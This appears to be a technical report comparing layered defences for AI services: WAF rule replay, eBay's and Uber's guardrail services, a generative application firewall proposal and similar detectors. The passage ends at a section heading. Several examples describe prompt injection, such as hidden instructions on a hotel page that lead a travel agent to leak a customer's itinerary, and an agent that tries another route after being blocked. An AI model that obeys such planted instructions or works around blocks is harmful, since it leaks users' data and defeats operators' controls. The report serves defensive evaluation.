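When a gateway rule blocks an attack, the attack never reaches the later rules, so nobody can tell from the logs whether those rules would have worked. Counterfactual replay tests this by switching off the rule that blocked the attack, resetting the copy of the service and running the attack again. JANUS repeats this until the attack succeeds or no other rule blocks it.

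Suppose a service has two rules. The gateway rejects very large requests, and the application refuses to rebuild objects of one dangerous type. Two known attacks both use large requests, but only Attack 1 uses the banned type.

| Rules switched on | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and application | Gateway blocks it | Gateway blocks it |
| Application only | Application blocks it | Succeeds |
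| Neither | Succeeds | No need to test |

With both rules on, the application rule blocks nothing, so an operator relying on the logs might delete it. The second run shows that this rule is a working backup against Attack 1. It also shows that only the size limit protects the service from Attack 2, so a smaller version of that attack might succeed. JANUS would keep the size limit and could look for a second rule against Attack 2.

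If the application rule had stopped both attacks, the operator could remove either rule but not both. JANUS therefore tests the complete set again after every removal.

In the benchmark, 89% of the reruns were conclusive. Another rule blocked the attack in 71% of all reruns, and the attack succeeded in 18%. In 8% the attack failed although no rule had blocked it, and in 3% the test itself broke down. Yang and colleagues also report that 94% of rule-and-attack pairs had a known result. This figure is probably higher than 89% because the initial run, with every rule on, already settles some pairs. They checked the method on 12 sets of rules with known answers, and it got 141 of 144 pairs right and left the other three undecided.

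Without counterfactual replay, the success rate of attacks against JANUS rose to 10.9% and the share of functions it broke rose to 5.2%. Replay needs only a copy of the service and a reliable test of whether an attack worked, so operators could also use it on rules they wrote by hand.

A company would not want to switch off its firewall on a live service to run this test. Vercel obtained related evidence by logging everything its inner rule blocked, since each entry meant an attack had passed the firewall. Vercel concluded that its firewall was highly effective, but it did not publish the number of entries.

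### Limits

JANUS handles one class of web attack, and only after someone has found the vulnerability and a working exploit. Six applications are too few to reliably estimate how it would perform elsewhere. The results also depend somewhat on the starting attack. When Yang and colleagues started from different attacks on six deployments where JANUS had previously stopped every attack, between 4.2% and 8.3% of the test attacks succeeded.

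JANUS relies on tests to avoid breaking normal functions. If nobody writes a test for a feature that customers use once a year, JANUS may break it undetected.

JANUS uses no moderation or account signals. Moderation would probably add little, because the malicious data is not meant for people to read. Account signals might help more, because the attacker has to log in first in nine of the 16 deployments, and risk control could detect a new account or a login from an unfamiliar device. The benchmark does not test whether these signals would have exposed the four attacks that JANUS missed.

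### What carries over to AI services

AI services run on ordinary software, which can contain the same kind of flaw. SGLang, an open-source framework for running language models, had a deserialization flaw with no available patch when the CERT Coordination Center published *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) in July. The center also describes two other SGLang flaws in which the dangerous data arrives through a message broker, a program that passes data between parts of a system. A WAF at the website's entrance would not normally inspect that traffic. In a similar case involving the message broker ActiveMQ, JANUS could use only system rules and stopped all four test attacks.

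A language model can also supply the dangerous data. NVD's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) describes how LangChain, a framework for building AI applications, could treat user data as one of its own trusted objects. For a related flaw in the JavaScript version, GitLab warns that an attacker can use prompt injection to control part of a model response that then reaches the vulnerable code. As with Lenovo's chatbot, the reliable check comes after the model has answered, and here it would be a filter on object types.

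The principle is harder to apply to the prompt itself. Decoding reduces every version of a type name to one form, but no similar step exists for the many ways of wording a malicious request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no built-in boundary between data and instructions, and that attackers can rephrase a blocked request endlessly. It recommends fixed limits on what the system can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, so there may be no suspicious phrase to find.

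For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to the type filter is a check on each action the model tries to take, such as contacting a web address. This check has to run outside the model. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* tested a list of permitted addresses written into the prompt. The list stopped every direct attack, but some instructions hidden in data from a tool still got through.

Counterfactual replay could be useful for agents too. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) sorts attacks by whether the model refused, started but then stopped, was blocked by the surrounding software, or completed the attack. This identifies the layer that decided the outcome. A replay could then show whether the software would have blocked the attack if the model had not refused.

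However, the results would be less dependable than for web rules. JANUS assumes that removing a rule does not send the attack down a different path, but Han found that a blocked model sometimes tries another way to achieve the same effect. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the same guardrails could reduce successful attacks on one model and increase them on another. Testers would therefore have to run each replay several times and start again whenever the model changed.

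JANUS also needs a clear test of success. Software can check whether an agent sent a file or changed a password, but whether a post counts as harassment depends on the policy and often on a reviewer's judgement. The method is therefore much better suited to limiting what agents do than to moderating what people or models write.

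## Shared guardrail services at eBay and Uber

JANUS coordinates layers that inspect web requests, but an AI product may also need several checks on the same text. In 2026, eBay and Uber each described a shared service that runs such checks in one place. eBay's service checks AI-written documents for payment disputes, and Uber's service checks messages between customers and AI agents.

### eBay's earlier chain of checks

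A payment dispute starts when a buyer asks a card company or PayPal to reverse a payment, for instance because a parcel never arrived. The payment institution makes the final decision, as eBay's *Handling Payment Disputes* explains. eBay sends the institution the seller's evidence and adds relevant information of its own, according to eBay's *Improvements to our payment dispute process*. A summary of this evidence has to make the seller's case briefly, follow the card network's rules and avoid leaking personal data.

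*Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration*, a June 2026 paper by Agaram Sundar and Morabia of eBay, describes the earlier arrangement. A language model wrote one draft, and separate services then looked for personal data, moderated the content and checked the format. If the draft failed, an employee dealt with it or the system prompted the model again.

Each service added delay, and each failure meant retrying or waiting for an employee. Teams also applied similar rules, such as what counts as a leak of personal data, in slightly different ways, and had to repeat every correction in several services. The paper does not measure these problems, so it is unclear how serious they were.

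A change made by one check can also invalidate another check's approval. Suppose a format check confirms that a document contains a tracking number, and a privacy check then removes the number. The document no longer meets the format rule, but the format check has already approved it. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studied this problem in AI agents that place orders, where correcting a price changes the total that a spending check must evaluate. Besanson recommends rerunning every check on the corrected version.

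eBay's shared service avoids most of this problem through the order of its steps. It masks personal data in the evidence before the model starts writing, and then scores each finished draft against all the rules.

### One score for every rule

The service first extracts the text from any images, such as a photo of a delivery label. The model then writes several drafts in parallel. Each check *j* gives a draft *y* a mark *gⱼ*(*y*) between 0 and 1, and has a weight *wⱼ* that reflects its importance. The compliance score is the weighted average:

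*C*(*y*) = Σ *wⱼgⱼ*(*y*) ÷ Σ *wⱼ*

If the best draft reaches a threshold, the service returns it. Otherwise the model writes more drafts until time runs out. The rules and thresholds are settings rather than code, so eBay can correct a rule once for every product that uses the service.

The average can hide a serious failure. With ten equally weighted checks, a draft that fails only the privacy check scores 90%. The loop can favour such a draft because it searches for the highest score.

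| Draft | Privacy mark | Mark on each of the other nine checks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| B | 1 | 0.85 | 86.5% |

With a threshold of 90%, the service would return draft A, which leaks personal data, instead of draft B, which might only be a little long and clumsy. A threshold of 95% would reject both at first. But in the paper's pseudocode, the service returns the highest-scoring draft when time runs out, even if it is below the threshold, so it would still return draft A. A diagram in the same paper shows such cases going to human review, and the live service may well do that.

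Agaram Sundar and Morabia report that a typical run makes five attempts, finishes within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance. They define the compliance percentage as the score above, so 91% is probably a typical score, not the share of documents that passed every check. For example, a document that failed one of eleven equally weighted checks would score 91%. eBay has not published its weights or its threshold, so readers cannot tell whether the missing 9% comes from minor formatting faults or exposed account numbers.

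Generating more drafts cannot correct a checker's mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives the limit on accuracy for systems that generate many drafts and submit one that a checker accepts. Suppose 60 of every 100 drafts are good, and the checker accepts 54 of those and 8 of the 40 bad ones. Then 54 of the 62 accepted drafts, or 87%, are good. Generating more drafts makes it more likely that the checker accepts at least one, but the chance of returning a good draft never rises above 87%. A system that picks the top-scoring draft has a different limit, which depends on how reliable the highest scores are.

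### Vetoes and human review

eBay could give privacy a larger weight. Besanson works out exactly when a weighted score lets through an item that fails one check completely. This happens if the threshold is no higher than the score the item could get from perfect marks on everything else. If privacy had a weight of 3 and the other nine checks had a weight of 1, a draft that failed only privacy would score 9/12, or 75%. A threshold of 80% would then stop every complete privacy failure. But a draft that failed one of the other checks could still score 92%, which is a problem if that check also matters.

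A veto is simpler. In the guardrail design from *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), any single danger verdict blocks the message, because averaging would dilute an isolated warning. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, applies the same principle to software that reads invoices and bank statements. The software must stay within a separate limit for each critical kind of error, whatever its overall score. Under this rule, eBay would discard every draft that fails the privacy check and use *C*(*y*) only to rank the rest, so Draft B would win.

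Vetoes also make false blocks more likely. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one badly calibrated check can dominate when the lowest score decides the outcome. If ten checks had vetoes and each independently failed 1% of good drafts, together they would reject 9.6% of them. It therefore makes sense to reserve vetoes for a few checks, such as privacy, where a failure does real harm.

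A person can review the doubtful cases, but review costs money and reviewers miss things. Lonkar gives a rule for when it is worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability that the document is correct, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the probability that an error remains afterwards. Review has the lower expected cost if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Suppose a review costs $5 and leaves an error in 3% of documents. If an error costs $200, reviewing saves money on average for any document with less than a 94.5% chance of being correct. If an error costs only $20, the cut-off falls to 72%. A document that is 90% likely to be correct should go to a reviewer in the first case but not in the second, so a single threshold for all documents would waste money on reviews or let through expensive errors.

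eBay has not reported how many documents go to human review or whether the shared service reduced that number. It did ask reviewers to rate AI-generated dispute evidence, and the average was about 3.2 out of 5, estimated from 318 labelled reviews. Reviewers wrote detailed comments in roughly three-quarters of cases but ticked a standard problem category in only about a tenth, so a dashboard that counted the ticks would miss much of what they noticed.

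Analysts also rated how well the software read text from images in 70 cases, and the median rating was 3.2 out of 5. They disagreed most about blurred and cropped images. Poor text extraction weakens the privacy check too, because the service cannot mask an account number it failed to read.

### Did the service win more disputes?

Agaram Sundar and Morabia compared disputes that used the new AI summaries with a control group.

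| Type of dispute | Won with the service | Won in the control group | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 301 of 659 (45.7%) | 536 of 1,548 (34.6%) | 11.0 (6.6 to 15.5) |
| Fraud | 253 of 501 (50.5%) | 345 of 708 (48.7%) | 1.8 (−3.9 to 7.5) |
| Item not received | 46 of 152 (30.3%) | 191 of 840 (22.7%) | 7.5 (0.2 to 15.7) |

eBay's overall win rate was 11 points higher with the service, but eBay did not assign disputes to the two groups at random. Fraud disputes, which eBay won more often in both groups, made up 76% of the cases with the service and 46% of the controls. If the control group had contained the same share of fraud disputes, its win rate would have been about 42.5%, and the gap would have been about 3 points. Other differences between the groups, such as the quality of the sellers' evidence, could shrink or widen that gap.

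Even a randomised version of this comparison would not isolate the guardrail's effect, because the service combines AI-written summaries with the checks on them. To measure the effect of the shared checks, eBay would have to compare the same summaries with and without them. Success in persuading a bank is also a poor measure of safety, since a persuasive document can still expose a customer's phone number.

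The paper does not show that the service is faster either, because it gives the 20-second limit but no delay for the old chain. It also omits the cost per summary. It gives no results with one draft instead of five, so it is unclear how much the loop contributes.

### Uber's description of what an agent may do

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, October 2026) describes Uber's guardrail service, which compares both the user's messages and the agent's replies with a written description of what the agent is for. If someone asks a ride-booking assistant for medical advice, the guardrail can block the request even though it is harmless in itself.

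The description has an *allowlist* of permitted kinds of request and reply and a *blocklist* of forbidden ones. A language model builds the first allowlist by reading the agent's code, instructions and tools, along with the product requirements, and inferring what users should be able to ask. The blocklist covers known attacks such as prompt injection, and each product team can decide whether to add harmless requests outside the agent's job. Where the two lists overlap, Uber resolves the conflict so that the classifier doesn't receive contradictory rules.

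Uber keeps a separate description for each agent but a common blocklist of attacks. When security staff add a new attack to that list, every agent gets the protection. The shared list addresses the problem eBay had with teams maintaining their own versions of a rule, while the separate descriptions let a banking assistant and a travel assistant have different jobs.

### Testing rules in shadow mode

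A new list inevitably omits some legitimate requests, so Uber first runs it in *shadow mode*, in which the guardrail checks real traffic against the list and records its decisions but does not block anything. Staff can then find legitimate requests that the list would have rejected and add them to it.

Later changes go through a similar process. Staff edit a copy of the list and test it on three sets of examples: clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of real traffic. They never use the examples that prompted a change to test whether it worked. After a person approves the new version, it runs in shadow mode and then on a limited share of traffic before fully replacing the old one. If something goes wrong, Uber restores the previous version.

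In shadow mode, a disagreement between the old and new lists is only a reason to investigate, since either could be wrong. Uber asks a stronger model to judge samples of real traffic without telling it what the guardrail decided. Reviewers then examine the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and some where they agree. Uber also limits how many examples can come from one source, which makes it harder for an attacker to widen the allowlist by sending the same odd request thousands of times.

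Other systems show why shadow mode is useful. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looked for repetitive, possibly fabricated text. On its first day in shadow mode, it raised false alarms about a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The developers fixed the rule that day, before it could affect anything. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that in tests of updates to AI-controlled robots, 40% of the detected faults appeared only in shadow mode, after the updates had gone through isolated tests.

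The same method works for company-wide usage limits and for firewalls. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway where a new limit counts usage from earlier in the current period, so it could block people immediately. Administrators therefore try limits in shadow mode or on a small group first. AWS offers a "count mode" for its WAF, but warns that it usually produces more matches than live use, because later rules still inspect requests that would otherwise have been blocked.

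A new rule protects nobody while it runs in shadow mode. Shadow mode also cannot show how people will respond to being blocked, such as whether attackers will reword their messages or customers will give up.

### The benchmark

Pal and colleagues built the PAGE benchmark around four imaginary assistants for office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Their main test used 2,000 messages, 1,004 that the guardrail should approve and 996 that it should block. They gave the same classifier different instructions and compared the results.

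| Instructions | Accuracy | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked | Out-of-scope messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| First allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| Blocklist only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

Replacing the general description with the refined allowlist cut the number of wrongly approved messages from 249 to 47. Most of the reduction came from requests outside the agent's job. The classifier already caught 92.6% of attacks with the general description, and the refined allowlist raised that to 97.0%.

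The blocklist reduced wrong approvals further but more than doubled false blocks. Half the messages in PAGE are bad. If only 1% of real traffic were bad and the error rates stayed the same, then for every 10,000 messages, adding the blocklist would stop about three more bad ones and block about 450 more legitimate ones. Uber's production policies nevertheless contain both lists, so the 95.9% result comes from a slightly different setup than the live service.

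The benchmark also favours the allowlist. Pal and colleagues based the labels on the same allowlist they gave the guardrail, while the general description did not include it. Most of the messages came from a language model or from templates, and none came from Uber's customers. The researchers refined the allowlist by studying its errors on PAGE, which could have inflated the score. To check for this, they refined it on one half and tested it on the other. The score of 96.0% on the second half is reassuring, although both halves came from the same generators.

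In a separate test from the main one, the guardrail blocked 92.2% of messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one. Blocking the whole message is sensible if someone books a hotel and adds an instruction to steal data, but a customer who books a hotel and also asks for a poem would lose the booking too.

Pal and colleagues also had AI models attack the guardrail over several turns. The guardrail blocked more than 85% of the strongest model's attacks even when that model had the exact allowlist, and at least 90% in the other tests. But the attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of the first-turn attacks, so a determined human or a less restricted model might succeed more often.

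### Errors and delay in production

Uber reports that the live guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of those it should block. These rates are better than the benchmark results, perhaps because ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases. Pal and colleagues do not give the number of messages, the period covered or the results for each agent, so the rates are hard to assess.

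The model that Uber deployed had done less well in an earlier test used to choose between models. On one representative production agent, it approved 99 to 100% of legitimate requests but also 15% of general attacks. A rival model approved only 7% of the attacks but took a median of 150 milliseconds, compared with 95 for the deployed model. Uber wanted at least 90% of checks to finish within 100 milliseconds, so it accepted weaker detection of attacks in return for speed and fewer false blocks.

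Uber later measured the delay per check on a single AI chip handling 5 to 50 requests per second. The median was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took longer than 100 milliseconds once the load reached 30 requests per second. These times exclude delays in the network and the rest of the application. A full exchange needs two checks, one for the message and one for the reply.

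The guardrail is fast partly because it outputs only one token, either allow or block. About 93% of its input is also the same each time, so the system can reuse earlier work. To keep the delay predictable, it rejects any input longer than 4,096 tokens without checking it, which affected 2.1% of a sample of production traffic. If Uber blocks those messages and most are legitimate, they alone would push the rate of false blocks above the reported figure of under 1%. The paper does not explain how it counts rejected inputs.

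### What each service joins and leaves out

| | eBay | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Checks it joins | Privacy, moderation, format and dispute rules | Job limits and attack rules, on messages and replies |
| What it inspects | Evidence and draft documents | One message or reply at a time |
| What it leaves out | Account risk, web requests | Account risk, web requests, tool use, earlier turns |

The missing check on tool use matters most for agents that can act. Suppose a customer asks a travel assistant to change a hotel booking, and a hotel's web page contains hidden instructions to send the customer's itinerary to a stranger. The request is legitimate, and the final reply may just confirm the new booking. Uber's guardrail could approve both and miss the leak, because it does not inspect the action that sent the itinerary. Pal and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from their tests and plan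 to check tool calls and whole conversations in future.

Uber already has a system that records such actions, but it covers employees' agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system collects prompts, the agents' reasoning and their tool calls from more than 7,200 computers. On Uber's own benchmark, it detected 67% of attacks with no false alarms. It collects this data once an hour, so most of its alerts come too late to stop an action, although a separate check can block leaked passwords and keys immediately. The Persona Guardrail paper does not mention ADR, and nothing published suggests that the two systems share information.

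Neither eBay nor Uber tested its guardrail service together with a WAF or an account-risk system. At Uber, for example, risk control might flag a new account on a suspicious device while the guardrail blocks several of the account's messages. Together, these signals could justify restricting the account, but Pal and colleagues do not report whether a blocked message affects an account's risk score, or whether a high risk score makes the guardrail stricter.

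## The Generative Application Firewall proposal

eBay and Uber each combined several checks on text but left web requests and account risk to other systems. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, propose putting nearly all the checks on an AI application behind one enforcement point, from traffic limits to the meaning of a whole conversation. They describe a design and report no measurements.

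All seven authors work at NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products. NeuralTrust advertises a generative application firewall on a sales page, *The First Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, which refers readers to the paper. The paper names eight outside endorsers, including people at Cambridge, MIT and Huawei, who according to a footnote speak for themselves and not necessarily for their institutions. A European Union grant paid for the work.

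### Five layers

Vendrell Farreny and colleagues use "layer" for a group of checks inside the firewall.

| Layer | What it checks | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Number of requests, network addresses | Floods of prompts |
| Access | Login, role, permitted tools | A user reaching a tool reserved for managers |
| Syntactic | Format and encoding of inputs, outputs and tool calls | Scripts or database commands hidden in text |
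| Semantic | Meaning of a single prompt | A jailbreak, which tries to make the model ignore its safety rules |
| Context | Whole conversation, pace of messages, series of tool calls | A prohibited request spread over several turns |

The layers are supposed to share records. The access layer links each user to a role and a set of permitted tools, and the context layer keeps the session history, including what the user asked and which tools the model called. The firewall can then enforce limits that can't be checked from a single message, such as a cap on how much data one conversation may release or how many jailbreaks a user may attempt. However, Vendrell Farreny and colleagues give no formula for combining weak signals from different layers. They call the context layer the hardest part to build and expect that it will often need a second language model. The tests of session scoring also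 show this difficulty.

The design would take over much of a WAF's work, all of a guardrail's and a little of risk control's. It does not cover payment records or the moderation of published posts. The paper mentions coordinated bots but does not explain how to link accounts, which was the central problem in the distillation campaigns.

### One request in four phases

Suppose Maya, a customer-service agent at an online shop, asks the shop's AI assistant to find a customer's late parcel and draft a reply. The firewall would handle her request in four phases.

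1. *Admission.* The firewall confirms that Maya is logged in, that she is within her request limit and that her message is well formed. It also looks up which tools the assistant may use for her. She may look up orders but not issue refunds.
2. *Generation.* The model starts work and asks for the order record. The firewall checks this tool call and monitors the record that comes back. It treats the record as untrusted, because a customer could have typed instructions to the model into the delivery notes.
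3. *Intervention.* Usually the firewall does nothing here. But if the record contains the driver's private phone number and the model copies it into the draft, the firewall can mask the number and let the rest through.
4. *Post-action.* The firewall logs its decision, the policy behind it and the reason. It then updates the session history for Maya's next message.

The paper defines four responses but leaves each company to decide when to use them. The shop might choose these rules:

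| Event | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tries to issue a refund for Maya | Block | The refund does not go through |
| The draft contains the driver's number | Redact | Maya sees the draft with the number masked |
| Maya asks whether the customer could sue | Redirect | The assistant refers her to the legal team |
| Maya looks up twice as many orders as usual | Alert | She carries on, and a security employee gets a notice |

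An alert suits the last case because the shop may be having a busy day. Blocking can also mean cutting off a reply partway through.

Vendrell Farreny and colleagues place the identity, rate and format checks in admission, but they do not say when the semantic check on the prompt has to finish. If that check were still running when the model called a tool, the tool might act before the firewall had detected an attack. The shop could perhaps accept that risk for a tool that only reads order records, but if the tool sends money, it would want the firewall to hold the call until every check was complete.

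If a detector fails or runs too slowly, the paper recommends that the firewall switch to stricter rules or human review and alert its operators, rather than let everything through. This protects data, but a fault in the firewall could then stop every AI product behind it, a risk also seen in Cloudflare's 2025 outages.

### Three places to put it

A firewall can only check traffic that passes through it. The paper offers three places to put it: in front of the application, between the application and the model, or beside each service as a *sidecar*, a small proxy that handles that service's traffic.

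| Placement | What it can see of Maya's request | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the application | Her message, login and network address, and the final reply | The order lookup, the record and any instructions the application adds to the prompt |
| Between application and model | The full prompt, the model's answer, and tool calls sent through the gateway | Her login and address unless the application passes them on, and model calls that go around the gateway |
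| Beside each service | Everything entering or leaving that service | Services without a sidecar, and earlier events elsewhere unless the sidecars share records |

A firewall placed at a single point may not receive all the data its five layers need. The network layer needs Maya's address, which is easiest to get at the front, while tool checks need traffic from behind the application.

NeuralTrust's own documentation reflects this. Its comparison of connection points tells customers that most deployments need more than one. The *Overview* of its integrations explains that the versions running at the edge of a customer's network, in front of the application, inspect requests but not responses. NeuralTrust also notes that its products share an organisation's settings but "not a single request path".

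The other connection points also depend on what the application sends them. NeuralTrust asks developers to include user and session identifiers whenever they have them, because its multi-turn and behavioural detectors rely on these. Many applications resend the whole conversation with every model call, so a gateway may still be able to read the history without an identifier, but it could not reliably link that conversation to the same person's other sessions.

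A competing product has similar limits. According to CrowdStrike's *Collectors Overview*, its gateway connections can block or redact both prompts and answers, while its browser extension can only monitor answers. Gateways also differ. CrowdStrike's *TrueFoundry AI Gateway Collector* describes one that sends prompts and answers for checking but not the content of tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools.

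In practice, then, the "single enforcement point" is likely to be one set of rules that a company enforces in several places. That would still help a company like eBay, whose teams had to correct the same rule in several services. But the firewall would treat Maya's request as one event only if each place used the same identifiers and had access to the same session history.

### How much delay does the firewall add?

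Vendrell Farreny and colleagues define the added delay as

Δ = p95(*t* with firewall) − p95(*t* without firewall)

where *t* is the response time of one request and p95 is the time within which 95% of requests finish. It is easy to mistake Δ for the 95th percentile of the delay that the firewall adds to each request. The two can be very different, because the slowest requests with the firewall may not be the ones it slowed down.

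Suppose Shop A's assistant receives 100 requests. Ninety are short questions, which the model starts to answer after 200 milliseconds. The other ten require a document search and take 1,000 milliseconds. The shop adds a firewall whose check takes 500 milliseconds. The check runs in the background during a document search and adds no time, but it delays the start of each short answer to 700 milliseconds. The p95 is 1,000 milliseconds before and after, so Δ is zero, although 90 of the 100 requests take half a second longer.

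Shop B has the opposite problem. Without a firewall, 96 of its 100 requests take 200 milliseconds and four take 1,000. Its firewall adds no noticeable delay to most requests but sends four of the fast ones to a slower check, which adds 800 milliseconds to each. Eight requests now take 1,000 milliseconds, which raises the p95 from 200 to 1,000.

| | p95 without firewall | p95 with firewall | Δ | 95th percentile of added delay |
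|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms | 0 ms | 500 ms |
| Shop B | 200 ms | 1,000 ms | 800 ms | 0 ms |

Δ is still useful to a company that has promised its customers a certain p95 latency, because it shows how much the firewall changes that figure. To learn how much the firewall delays individual users, the company should record how long each request waits for it and look at the distribution of those waits.

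The measure also misses any delay the firewall adds after the model begins its output, because the paper stops timing *t* at that point, despite calling it "end-to-end latency". If the model starts writing Maya's reply after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 6.5, a firewall that held back the whole reply to check it for phone numbers would make her wait at least 6.5 seconds for the first word. Δ would include none of that extra wait, nor the time spent checking tool calls that the model makes after its output has begun. A fuller test would also record when the user sees the first word and when the task is complete.

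NeuralTrust's published speeds do not answer this question. *The Agent Gateway built for security* advertises less than 100 milliseconds "added at p95" with prompt checks and data masking switched on, but does not specify whether this means Δ or the 95th percentile of added delay. The company's speed test against other gateways, *TrustGate vs Others*, gives average response times, which can hide a minority of slow responses.

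### One enforcement point or one model?

All traffic can pass through one enforcement point without one model having to judge every risk. Two other guardrail systems illustrate the choice of whether to rely on a single model.

OpenGuardrails, an open-source platform, uses one language model to detect both harmful content and attempts to manipulate a model, such as prompt injection. A separate program finds and masks personal data. In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) explain that the model estimates the probability that a text is unsafe, and the platform compares this probability with a threshold. Each request can have its own threshold and list of forbidden categories, so a bank and a fiction-writing site could share the model.

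Wang and Li report that OpenGuardrails had the highest average F1 score in all six of their comparisons with other guardrail models, covering prompts and responses in English, Chinese and a wider mix of languages. On English responses, it averaged 88.5 and the best rival 80.5, but most of that gap came from one of the four datasets, where OpenGuardrails scored 95.4 and no rival scored above 71. On the other three, it led by about two points. Wang and Li give no separate score for prompt injection, so their results provide little evidence of how well one model can detect both harmful content and prompt injection. The model's p95 response time was 275 milliseconds, which is fast for a language model but would take up much of the time a chatbot has to produce its first word.

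IBM's OneShield runs many small detectors at the same time. Some classify text, for instance as medical advice or a reference to self-harm. Others extract personal data or compare the text with protected documents. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy manager that receives all the findings and decides whether to allow, mask or block the text. It might allow a person's name or mildly offensive language, but block a sentence that combines a name with any sign of hate. Neither detector could make that decision alone, so this is a small example of closing a weak-signal gap.

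OneShield has had more practical use than the GAF paper's design. IBM has run it internally since late 2023, typically on thousands of requests a day. It also screened more than 1,200 contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project in which volunteers submit training examples for language models. Human reviewers confirmed violations in 8.25% of the contributions, or about 100. DeLuca and colleagues do not say how many violations the system missed or how many false warnings the reviewers had to read.

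They do give such figures for the self-harm detector, whose warnings were much less reliable outside the laboratory. On test data, 96% of its warnings were correct. On different parts of the InstructLab contributions, only 30% to 38% were, although the detector missed no cases there. Self-harm material was so rare in the contributions that false warnings outnumbered correct ones.

Running detectors in parallel saves time, but the policy manager has to wait for the slowest one. If ten detectors were each independently slow on 5% of requests, about 40% of requests would wait for at least one slow detector. DeLuca and colleagues report that their slowest detector, for personal data, took an average of 0.521 milliseconds on short prompts. That is nearly 80 times faster than the small classifiers that Kumar and colleagues timed, so the reported unit may be wrong.

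Separate detectors are probably easier to maintain. IBM can replace its self-harm detector without affecting the one for personal data, whereas retraining a single model to fix one weakness may change how it classifies other risks. A single model is simpler to install and may handle a complicated prompt better than a small classifier does. A GAF could use either, since both check text and leave logins, network traffic and tool permissions to other software.

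### What has NeuralTrust tested and built?

The paper supports its design with an invented example and an analogy with the history of WAFs. It recommends that companies measure detection, false alarms and delay using single-turn and multi-turn attacks. It also proposes rating products with up to five stars, one for each layer. To earn a star, a product must provide "full coverage" of that layer and also cover all the layers below it. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues set no threshold for full coverage, so two companies could give their own products five stars for very different levels of protection.

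Nobody appears to have published a test of a complete GAF since then. NeuralTrust tested its individual detectors in July 2026. On a set of 21,600 prompts in nine languages, its jailbreak detector caught 92% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate prompts. The company acknowledges that building the test around its own categories of attack gave it an advantage. The test scored prompts one at a time, so it covers the semantic layer but not the context layer.

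On the same prompts, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 74% of attacks at its most sensitive setting. NeuralTrust describes this as a comparison at matched false-positive rates, but its table gives Bedrock a rate of 0.0%. If 100 of every 10,000 prompts were attacks, NeuralTrust's detector would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag about 228 legitimate prompts. Bedrock would catch 74 and wrongly flag at most five, a result many companies would prefer.

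The closest thing to an implementation is NeuralTrust's TrustGate, a gateway between applications and models, used with the company's detection service, TrustGuard. The setup guide for this combination, *TrustGate*, differs from the paper on some important points.

| | Paper | TrustGate with TrustGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Reply that appears as the model writes it | The firewall can mask or stop it midway | The check runs after the user has received the reply |
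| Detection service unavailable | Stricter rules or human review | Traffic continues by default, though customers can change this |
| Possible responses | Block, redact, redirect, alert | Block, redact, monitor |

Customers also have to set up the content checks themselves. NeuralTrust's *TrustGate* (2026), the page for the open-source gateway, lists built-in plugins for tasks such as rate limits and caching, but none that check prompts for attacks or sensitive data. NeuralTrust warns that a connection with no matching policy lets everything through uninspected, and that the console doesn't flag the problem.

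With this product, Maya could see the driver's phone number if the assistant displayed its reply while still writing it. The guide recommends running essential checks on the request or turning off this kind of display. Checking Maya's request would not help, because the number comes from the order record. The shop could instead have the gateway mask the number in the record before the model reads it, if the order lookup passes through the gateway.

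## Cloudflare's combined firewall and the outages of 2025

Cloudflare already sells part of what the Generative Application Firewall paper proposes. Its WAF can check a prompt before it reaches a chatbot, and one rule can combine the result with the estimated likelihood that a bot sent the prompt. The main objection to combining these checks in one shared layer is that a single fault can take down every service behind it, which happened to Cloudflare twice in late 2025.

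### From Firewall for AI to AI Security for Apps

Cloudflare (2025) announced an open beta of Firewall for AI in March of that year. The product, now called AI Security for Apps, has been on general sale since 11 March 2026. Cloudflare made the tool that finds AI applications on a company's websites free for every customer (*AI Security for Apps is now generally available*, 2026). The checks on prompts are a paid extra for Enterprise customers. Cloudflare said in March 2026 that it planned to offer everything on all plans "soon", but the product's documentation page, *AI Security for Apps*, still listed the checks as Enterprise-only in August.

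Other suppliers are also combining these layers. Alibaba Cloud's guardrail service connects to its WAF and AI gateway, and Fastly launched a competing product in September 2026.

### The path of a prompt

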